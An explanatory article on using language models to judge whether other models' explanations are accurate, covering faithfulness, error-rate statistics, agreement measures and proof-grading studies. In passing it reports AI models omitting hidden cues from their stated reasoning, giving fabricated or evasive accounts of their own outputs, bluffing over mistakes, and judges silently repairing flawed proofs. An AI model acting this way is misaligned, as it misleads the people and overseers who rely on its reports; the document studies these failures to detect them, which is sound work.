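# Using language models to judge whether explanations are accurate

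## What an explanation judge does and what it must catch

An explanation judge is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that assesses explanations. Another language model, called the explainer, usually writes them. The judge is meant to find false statements, contradictions or gaps in the reasoning, and ambiguities that matter to the reader. Researchers and developers use such judges mostly because they have many explanations to assess. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had three judges rate 2,800 explanations each. Having people do this would be slow and costly.

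Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and published the first systematic study of it, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But the votes recorded preferences, and a reader can easily prefer an answer that contains a false statement.

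### One judging call

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take their general description of a call to a judge model from an earlier survey. The judge receives the text to assess, the criteria, and an instruction to rate one text alone or to compare several. Sometimes it also receives a reference, which may be a correct answer, a marking scheme or a record to check the text against. It returns a result, such as a score or a label, and often its reasons and suggestions for improvement.

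Arunkumar V, for example, used a language model to judge explanations of why a rule system denied a person's request, such as an application for public housing. The prompt starts with the facts of the case, the rules, a sentence on how the rules combine, and the decision. It then states what the person cannot change, which is the thing they are asking for, and gives the explanation. The judge answers three questions, each with a whole number from 1 to 5: whether the reasons are true of this case under the rules, whether the system would allow the request if the person changed exactly the facts that the explanation names, and how good the explanation is overall for the person who was denied. It replies with three numbers in a fixed format that a program can read.

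Other calls require more than numbers. *QED-Nano* (2026) uses a grading prompt for mathematical proofs that includes a marking scheme and requires an overall analysis, then the points for each step with reasons, then a total. The prompt also warns that language models "often bluff, hiding their mistakes in subtle areas". Some prompts require a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely the verdict is to be right.

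A reference changes the task a good deal. With one, the judge compares two texts; without one, it has to work out the truth by itself. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, with the answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, that fell to 6, and when the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate call and then pasted its solution in as the reference, to 3. So even a reference that the judge produced itself helped, apparently because the wrong answer was not in view while the judge was solving the problem. (This is a tiny test on an old model, and it's only here to show the mechanism.)

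The judge's written reasons are also a language model's explanation, so they may not accurately describe how it reached the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) recounts earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models often rely on hidden cues in a prompt and leave those cues out of their written reasoning. A reason that points to a specific error is still useful, because someone can check the error.

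The consequences of a judge's mistake depend on how its verdict is used. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish between using a judge to measure how good a model is, to improve a model during training, and to build datasets. A company might also hold back any explanation that the judge flags. If the judge misses a flaw during this kind of screening, the flawed explanation reaches one reader, whereas in training the explainer is rewarded for the flaw and may learn to repeat it.

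### Explanations of a matter and explanations of a model

"Judging another model's explanation" can mean two quite different jobs.

In one kind of case, a model has explained something in the outside world, and the judge checks the explanation against the facts. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) is a simple example. A model wrote short texts recommending products for their sustainability, and GPT-5.2 checked each text against a verified attribute of the product, labelling 99.2% of them as supported.

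In the other, the explanation is about how a model works or why it gave some output. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives an example. The researchers inserted a hint into a model's private reasoning. The hint gave grounds for leaving out an item that the model normally lists. Then they asked the model why it had left the item out. The judge received the hint, the missing item, the answer and the model's explanation, and had to label the explanation "disclosure" (it acknowledged the hint's influence), "fabricated" or "evasive".

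Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse. An explanation is *accurate* if what it states is true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of the other two terms. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how well it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and the human judge mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any readable explanation simplifies what the model did, so the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

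Faithfulness is mostly irrelevant when the explanation is about something other than a model. Whether a proof is valid, for example, doesn't depend on how the model produced it. But when the explanation is about a model's decision, faithfulness is part of accuracy, because the claims are about the model. The claim "the model refused the loan because of the applicant's large debts" may be false even if the applicant does have large debts.

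This affects what can serve as a reference. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with correct answers supplied by people, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer would describe the process that produced it, mistakes included. In *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a model watched a video, said whether a description of it was true, and explained its answer. The judge was given the right answer and asked whether the explanation was valid and consistent with it. This is a reasonable way to check whether the explanation is accurate about the video, but it can't show whether the stated reasons produced the model's answer. The hint in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* is a different sort of reference because it is evidence about the model.

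Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. The argument seems to apply to a language model that has only the text. Its rating will mostly reflect plausibility, whatever quality the prompt names. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, had GPT-4o, a smaller model and 38 people rate explanations of a program that sorts iris flowers into two species. The raters scored five statements, all of the same kind as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process". GPT-4o gave clearly different ratings to two types of explanation and to no explanation, but its success at predicting the species did not differ significantly between the three.

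### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's scoring model turns down a loan, and a language model writes this explanation:

> The lending model refused this application mainly because debt payments take up 52% of the applicant's monthly income. The applicant has paid every bill on time for the past three years. A recent credit check also counted against the application. Two late payments last year lowered the score further. The applicant's postcode did not affect the decision.

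The 52% figure is false. The application form gives an income of $4,000 a month and debt payments of $1,800, which is 45% of income. The judge can't detect the error from the wording alone, so it needs the form in its prompt and has to do the division.

The judge can see the contradiction without any form. Nobody can have paid every bill on time for three years and also paid two of them late last year. The judge only has to compare two sentences, though they aren't adjacent and might be pages apart in a long explanation. The comparison shows that one of them is false, but the judge needs the payment record to tell which.

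"A recent credit check also counted against the application" has two readings. The check may have turned up something bad, or the check itself may have lowered the applicant's credit score. The second reading is plausible because *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on US lending rules, mentions the number of inquiries as a possible key factor in a credit score. An applicant who assumes the first reading will look for errors in their credit record, while one who assumes the second will wait a while before applying elsewhere. To catch the ambiguity, a judge needs some knowledge of lending and a prompt that identifies the reader and includes a question about ambiguity. Otherwise it may well consider only one reading and accept the sentence because that reading makes sense.

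Careful reading cannot settle the claim about the postcode. The judge would need evidence about the lending model, such as a list of its inputs or the result of running the same application again with a different postcode. With only the text, the right verdict is "cannot tell", and a prompt that offers only "accept" and "reject" forces the judge to guess. Strictly speaking, the judge cannot verify "mainly because" in the opening sentence either, since the form shows how large the debts are but not how much they affected the score.

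Some of this is a legal requirement for real lenders in the United States. Under the CFPB commentary, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which in effect requires them to be faithful. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary is less strict about clarity, and a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

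The rule about leaving things out matters because an explanation can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. In a case from Arunkumar V, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which bars admission. The explainer, a small open model called Gemma-4-12B, mentioned only the assets. If the family gets its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home. A judge that checks only the stated reason against the rules will find nothing wrong with it. To catch the omission, the judge needs all the rules and all the facts, and must be asked what would happen if the family followed the explanation.

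### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a judge flags 70 of 100 flawed explanations and 10 of 100 sound ones. Its *detection rate*, the share of flawed explanations it flags, is 70%. Its *miss rate*, the share of flawed explanations it passes, is 30%. Its *false alarm rate*, the share of sound explanations it flags, is 10%. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a judge that flags every explanation has a detection rate of 100%.

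These rates require a yes-or-no verdict. Many judges give a score instead, and a common measure for them is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If flawed explanations are the positive cases and the judge scores how suspicious each text is, AUROC is the chance that a random flawed explanation scores higher than a random sound one, with ties counting half. For example, if three flawed explanations score 9, 7 and 4, and two sound ones score 5 and 2, the flawed text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

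AUROC measures only the ranking. If somebody decides to flag scores above 8, this same judge catches one flaw out of three.

The housing example shows how much an AUROC depends on the question in the prompt. Arunkumar V tested whether three judges' ratings could separate explanations that named enough to get the decision reversed from those that did not. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5, and their AUROCs were between 0.56 and 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

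Papers use conflicting names for the error rates, mainly because they differ on which case counts as "positive". Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges on answers to questions about images. They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so a "false alarm" happens when the judge accepts a wrong answer. Without explanations attached, their judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones on average. The false-alarm rate is therefore 57.6% by their definition and 23.3% by the definition above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also treats "correct" as the positive case, which makes "specificity" the rate at which a judge catches errors. In medical testing, where disease is the positive case, the equivalent rate is called "sensitivity".

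| Label in the paper | Where | Equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct rejection rate | Cai and colleagues | Detection rate |
| Incorrect rejection rate | Cai and colleagues | False alarm rate |
| False-alarm rate | Cai and colleagues | Miss rate |
| Specificity | *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | Detection rate |
| One minus sensitivity | *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | False alarm rate |
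| Failure rate (mathematics test) | Zheng and colleagues | Miss rate |

Swapping which case counts as positive doesn't change AUROC, as long as the score is also reversed. All error rates from here on use the terms in the right-hand column, even where the original paper used different ones.

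## How often a judge must catch flaws before its approval means much

Someone who receives an approved explanation wants to know how likely it is to be flawed. The detection rate is the share of flawed explanations that the judge catches, so it doesn't give the share of approved explanations that are flawed. Calculating that share with Bayes' rule also requires the base rate, which is the share of all explanations that are flawed.

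Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are flawed, and the judge flags 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. It passes 20 flawed explanations and 810 sound ones, so 2.4% of the explanations it passes are flawed. It flags 80 flawed explanations and 90 sound ones, so only 47% of its flags are right. That share is low because there are nine sound explanations for every flawed one.

With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

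flawed share of passed explanations = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If half the explanations are flawed, the same judge passes 550, of which 100 (18.2%) are flawed. So a pass from a judge that catches 80% of flaws can be much more or less reliable, depending on how common flaws are.

The formula is simpler in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an explanation is flawed by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which for this judge is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, whatever the base rate. For a judge that flags at random, the factor is 1, so its approval is no evidence that an explanation is accurate.

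We can solve the same equation for the detection rate needed to meet a target. Suppose 10% of explanations are flawed, the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, and we want at most 1% of those it passes to be flawed. The odds that an explanation is flawed have to fall from 1/9 before judging to 1/99 after it passes. The miss rate can therefore be at most 0.9 × 9/99, or 8.2%, so the judge has to catch about 92% of flaws. If half the explanations are flawed, it has to catch 99.1%.

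All of this treats the detection rate as one number, when it is really an average over kinds of flaw. A judge that sees only the loan application will miss nearly every false claim about what the lending model did, and those claims will be overrepresented in what it passes. For the same reason, running the judge twice helps less than the arithmetic suggests. An 80% detection rate becomes 96% only if the two verdicts are independent, and the same model reading the same text will probably miss the same things. (Measured detection rates are the subject of "How well models find false statements and faulty reasoning".)

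### How many planted flaws a test needs

The usual way to measure a judge's detection rate is to put errors into sound texts and count how many it flags. If the judge's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all n errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. When it does catch them all, setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

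Catching 36 out of 36 planted flaws therefore supports a miss rate below 8.0%, which is within the 8.2% allowed above. (Catching 35 out of 35 gives a bound of 8.203%, which is slightly too high.) If the judge misses one flaw, the test needs 57 flaws instead of 36. Supporting a miss rate below 1% takes 299 planted flaws, all caught. Good judges also often fail small tests. A judge with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 48% chance of catching 36 out of 36.

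In *HalluPeer* (2026), researchers trained a model, Qwen3-32B, to spot false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 errors. The model caught all 20, but a sample that small supports only a miss rate below 13.9%. Its false alarm rate was 22.1%, so if each error was in a different review, it raised about 250 false alarms and only about 7% of its flags were right. Even with a 13.9% miss rate, only about 0.3% of the reviews it passed would be flawed, but that is mostly because only 1.7% of the reviews were flawed to begin with.

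The bound also assumes that the planted flaws resemble the ones the judge will meet in use, which there is good reason to doubt. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested whether models could locate false details in long image captions. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that the model flags. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The paper attributes the gap to planted errors being local changes to clean text, whereas real ones are entangled with how the model produced the whole caption. In the loan letter, a planted "52%" might clash with a correct figure two sentences later, but a model that had produced the 52% itself would probably have written the rest of the letter to fit. F1 also falls when errors are rarer, so some of the gap may not reflect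 difficulty. The models' ranking was much the same on both sets, so planted flaws may be good enough for choosing between judges even if they overstate the detection rate.

The labels can be wrong too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that a model told to insert an error sometimes fails to, and that the supposedly clean texts may contain natural errors. A judge that correctly passes a text where the insertion failed is scored as missing a flaw, and one that correctly flags a natural error is scored as raising a false alarm.

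As a compromise, researchers can create conditions in which a model is likely to make mistakes, then collect those mistakes. *Mycelium* (2026) calls the result semi-natural data. The gap between catching planted errors and catching real ones isn't universal. The *HalluPeer* model was trained only on planted errors and still caught all the real ones. A careful test would probably use many planted flaws and a smaller set of natural ones as a check.

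### Correcting the flag rate

The base rate is often the hardest input to get. The share of explanations the judge flags is a poor substitute, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. In the example, the judge flags 17% when 10% are flawed.

If the two error rates are known, this is easy to undo. The flag rate p is made up of caught flaws and false alarms, so p = bd + (1 − b)f. Solving for b gives:

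b = (p − f) / (d − f)

With the numbers above, (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the true base rate. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for language-model judges, with the condition that d > f.

In practice d and f are estimates from a set of explanations that people have labelled, and their uncertainty carries over to the answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that includes it. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected estimate is

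[p(1 − p)/n + b²d(1 − d)/m + (1 − b)²f(1 − f)/s] / (d − f)²

where n is the number of explanations judged, and m and s are the numbers of flawed and sound explanations in the labelled set. With 1,000 judged explanations and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the 95% interval around 10% runs from about 2% to 18%. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, because most explanations are sound. The paper therefore recommends a small pilot, followed by an uneven split of the remaining labels. Here its rule would give roughly 45 flawed and 155 sound explanations, which narrows the interval from ±8.3 points to ±7.1.

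That is a disappointing return on 200 human labels. If people simply labelled 200 random explanations and ignored the judge, the interval would be about ±4.2 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the judge is worth using for this purpose. If it is equally accurate on flawed and sound texts, its formula requires that accuracy to be at least 85% when half the texts are flawed, and about 93% when 10% are. None of the seven judges that the researchers tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better, was good enough. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was. (The judge may of course still be useful for finding *which* explanations are flawed.)

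The corrected intervals are wide, but they contain the true value about as often as they should. In simulations with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, intervals from raw judge scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

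The correction works even if the base rate differs between the labelled set and the new texts, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied those two rates to 65,704 pairs and computed intervals by redrawing both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times.

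Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how wrong an estimate can be when the assumption fails. Mistral Large, one of two judges, marked biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. This happened because Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (d − f was 0.09) and did much better on Qwen's (0.38). The formula divides by d − f, so any mismatch in error rates distorts the result more as the judge gets worse.

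Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A different method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the judge less weight the worse it is. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting d − f for each model before trusting any corrected comparison, and making a weaker claim when d − f is low or differs between models. An explanation judge's error rates on one explainer's texts may therefore not hold for another's.

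### Agreement with people

Many validation studies report how often the judge agrees with human labels, but neither error rate. Agreement can be very high even when the judge misses a large share of the flaws.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that looked for the 83 policy violations among 1,000 model responses. The kappas in the table and the row for a judge that passes everything are calculated from the paper's counts.

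| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Kappa | Flaws missed (of 83) | False alarms (of 917) | Flawed share of passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 84.7% | 0.38 | 20 (24%) | 133 (15%) | 2.5% |
| B | 89.5% | 0.42 | 36 (43%) | 69 (8%) | 4.1% |
| Passes everything | 91.7% | 0 | 83 (100%) | 0 | 8.3% |

The judge that flags nothing has the highest agreement, because flaws are so rare that missing all 83 lowers agreement less than a moderate number of false alarms would.

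The standard remedy is Cohen's kappa, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged as many texts as before but chose them at random. Judge B flags 116 texts and the labels mark 83, so pₑ is 0.116 × 0.083 + 0.884 × 0.917 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.895 − 0.820)/0.180 = 0.42. A judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, but B still scores higher than A, even though B misses nearly twice as many flaws. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, the average of the detection rate and one minus the false alarm rate, on which A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.75. That suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. For screening explanations, it seems better to report the detection and false alarm rates separately, since the Bayes calculation needs both.

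Kappa can also make a good result look bad. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters who approved 99% and 95% of items agreed on 94% of them, but kappa was −0.02. With almost no rejections to compare, kappa provided very little information about either rater. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa. One of these, PABAK, is twice the raw agreement minus one when there are two labels, so it would give the judge that passes everything a high score of 0.83.

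There is no agreed pass mark. A common scale for kappa calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) uses 0.70 as a benchmark but states that it is not a universal threshold. In 2023, GPT-4 reached 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity* and found that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of that drop is probably due to ties, which the raw figure excludes. With two equally common labels and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

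Other standards compare the judge's performance with a person's. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 models and three people per item score 1,994 answers against reference answers. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. But a judge that is always a bit too harsh can still correlate almost perfectly, so the researchers added a second test. They put each model in a group with the three people, computed kappa for every pair, and measured how many standard deviations the model's average kappa was from the human average. The 23 models within one standard deviation counted as "human-like". Another four also passed because they agreed with the people more than the people agreed with each other, though Han and colleagues can't say whether these models were more reliable or just missing nuances. GPT-4o and gpt-5-chat failed,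 with kappas of 0.73 and 0.72 against a human baseline of 0.80. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, so the exact cutoff shouldn't be given much weight.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others, counting ties for both. The model wins against that person if it does significantly better than the person's score minus an allowance. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, to reflect how much cheaper the model is. The test repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them. With an allowance below 0.05, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset, and with one above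 0.3, nearly every model passed.

The basic version of this test is unreliable when flaws are rare. In one set of ratings, 89% of the human scores for summaries' consistency were the top mark, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave the top mark would pass. Mistral-7B, a small model, did pass on consistency because it gave top marks about as often as people did, while stronger models gave them only about 30% of the time. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues give more weight to items with rare labels.

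*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from partly the same team, replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's and checks that disagreement in the group grows by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. The test corrects for chance agreement, so a model that always gives the most common label should fail unless the people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a random model began to pass only when human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the pairings, or 47% with the best prompt for each. On one dataset that had independent correct answers, 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as the people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

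None of these tests can detect an error that the judge shares with the human annotators. Chehbouni and colleagues add that human labels for text quality are often inconsistent because the instructions are vague or the criteria undefined. They also note that a judge's correlation with people can look artificially high when the people are unsure. If annotators tend to accept a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model refused a loan, a judge that accepts it too will be scored as agreeing with them. To detect the shared error, somebody would have to establish the flaws independently of the annotators' impressions, for instance by planting them or by rerunning the lending model.

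## How well models find false statements and faulty reasoning

Mathematical proofs are good for testing a judge because one bad step makes a proof invalid, and experts usually agree on whether there is one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of proofs that language models had written for olympiad problems (hard competition problems for school students). Human experts had already graded the proofs, mostly on a scale from 0 to 7, and only full marks counted as correct. The judges received the problem and the proof, without a reference solution or marking scheme, and had to answer "correct" or "incorrect".

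Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guessing would give 50%. Qwen3.5-35B is a small open model, meaning that anyone can download and run it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were the two frontier models in the test. (Both are older than the strongest models of late 2026, as are nearly all the judges in this section, so current models may well do better.)

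The small models did worse than the frontier models mainly because they missed more flaws. On average, their miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher, while the false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The small models also changed their verdicts more often when Naik and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same proof with the same prompt.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Naik and colleagues took three prompts from existing benchmarks: one with minimal instructions, one with a marking scale, and one that required a strict check of every step. Switching to the strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points at its high reasoning setting, where the model works through a problem at length before answering. With this prompt, most judges missed almost no flawed proofs, but only because they also rejected many sound ones. Naik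 and colleagues suggest that a judge going step by step can overlook how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

When the judges missed flaws, they often did so in one of two ways. In one proof, the writer had combined several inequalities invalidly, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, repeated the same combination in its own analysis and approved it. In another proof, the writer had left out some cases, and the judge supplied the missing argument itself and marked the proof correct. Naik and colleagues found both errors in all the models.

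A model with strong knowledge of a subject can fill a gap in an explanation without reporting it. This silent repair seems especially bad when the model is judging explanations, because the person who needs the explanation often can't fill the gap.

### Twelve prompts and a vote

Naik and colleagues asked whether small models miss errors because they can't recognise them or because ordinary prompts don't get them to look. They took 140 flawed proofs and 60 correct ones, and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each flawed proof using a correct proof and a marking scheme. The researchers checked 15 of these descriptions by hand. Claude Code, a coding agent, then repeatedly rewrote a set of prompts, aiming for at least one prompt per flawed proof that led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error.

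The search ended with 12 prompts that together caught 137 of the 140 errors. With one, the judge looks for a simple counterexample to every lemma. With another, it checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises. With a third, it repairs the proof and rejects it if it needed repairs, so the judge's tendency to fix errors without reporting them helps to detect them.

The model could recognise nearly all the errors, but its detection rate in use would probably be lower than 137 out of 140, because the agent tuned the prompts on these same proofs and an error counted as caught if any of the 12 prompts found it. The strictest single prompt found 108. The prompts also worked less well with Qwen3.5-35B, identifying errors in only 90 proofs, compared with 137 for GPT-OSS-20B. For both models, about 85% of the identified errors matched the descriptions.

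False alarms are the bigger problem, with individual prompts having false alarm rates of up to 37.3% on sound proofs. If a single objection were enough to reject a proof, the false alarm rate for the whole set of prompts would be at least that high, and probably much higher.

Naik and colleagues therefore searched again, this time for the prompts and voting rule that gave the best balanced accuracy. The resulting method also uses 12 calls to the judge, but now five calls use the same general grading prompt and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

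A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose the calls are independent, and each wrongly objects to 20% of sound proofs and rightly objects to 60% of flawed ones. If one objection is enough to reject a proof, the judge catches almost every flawed proof but also rejects 93% of sound ones. If five are required, it still catches 94% of flawed proofs and rejects only 7% of sound ones. Real calls aren't independent, so the gain is smaller in practice.

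On a benchmark of 1,000 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B with the vote had a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 14% each, while GPT-5.2 at high reasoning missed only 5% without any vote. The benchmark included the 200 proofs used for tuning, but the gains carried over to material the search had not used. On ProofBench, another of the three datasets, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

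A judge with both error rates at 14% would pass 14% of flawed explanations and reject 14% of sound ones. If 10% of all explanations were flawed, about 1.8% of those it passed would be flawed. If half were flawed, the figure would be 14%.

The vote works because the prompts differ. When Naik and colleagues merged all 12 prompts into one long prompt, the judge did about as well as with an ordinary prompt. Taking a vote over 12 runs of the best single prompt also did worse than using the varied set. If a model is unsure about a proof, the votes from repeated calls with the same prompt tend to fall close to the cut-off, so the result can change from one run to the next.

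### Grading with and without a reference

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked judges to grade proofs. This also requires judges to work out how serious a flaw is, whereas Naik and colleagues' judges only had to say whether a proof was correct. Ospanov and Feng's team inserted errors into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing errors that should lower the grade by a known number of points under the marking scheme. The most common were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts graded each of the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7.

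The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for grades on a scale. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

kappa = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions that got grade i from the expert and grade j from the judge, and Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the judge had assigned the same grades at random. As with ordinary kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A four-point disagreement on one solution counts as much as one-point disagreements on 16 solutions.

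The two experts reached 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Without a reference or marking scheme, no judge scored above 0.53, even when the researchers took the most common grade from 16 runs. Judges given both still scored below 0.70, which Ospanov and colleagues take from educational testing as a rough minimum for automated scoring.

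These results come from a different task than Naik and colleagues' balanced accuracy, which looks much better. A judge that notices every planted flaw but deducts three points too many each time would have a perfect detection rate and a mediocre kappa. The experts also find grading harder than giving a plain verdict. Ospanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which graders of competition proofs agreed on about 90% of right-or-wrong verdicts.

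The reference did not help every judge. The table gives the average kappa over single runs for some of the models.

| Judge | With reference and marking scheme | With neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning on) | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
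| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 |

With only 48 solutions, small differences don't mean much, but the drop for Qwen3.5-27B is large. Ospanov and colleagues found that the smaller models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

Most judges also gave scores that were too high when they had the reference. On average, GPT-5 gave about one point too many, Qwen3.5-27B nearly two, and the much older GPT-4o three. One possible reason is that the flawed solutions were edited copies of the reference. A judge that compares the two texts will find that they mostly match, and may give too little weight to the one difference. If so, a reference might mislead judges less when the explainer wrote its text independently of it.

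Ospanov and colleagues also tried a procedure called MABGrader, in which the model writes a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then rates how fair each defence is. The procedure makes more calls for grades that look promising or that it has tried less often. Compared with the best majority vote over 16 runs, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66. MABGrader depends on the reference, so it doesn't help with explanations that don't have one.

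Reference answers can also be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that six physics benchmarks had marked as incorrect. On the three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, they reviewed 152 such answers and found the model at fault in only four. In the rest, the question or reference answer was faulty, or the grader had rejected a correct answer.

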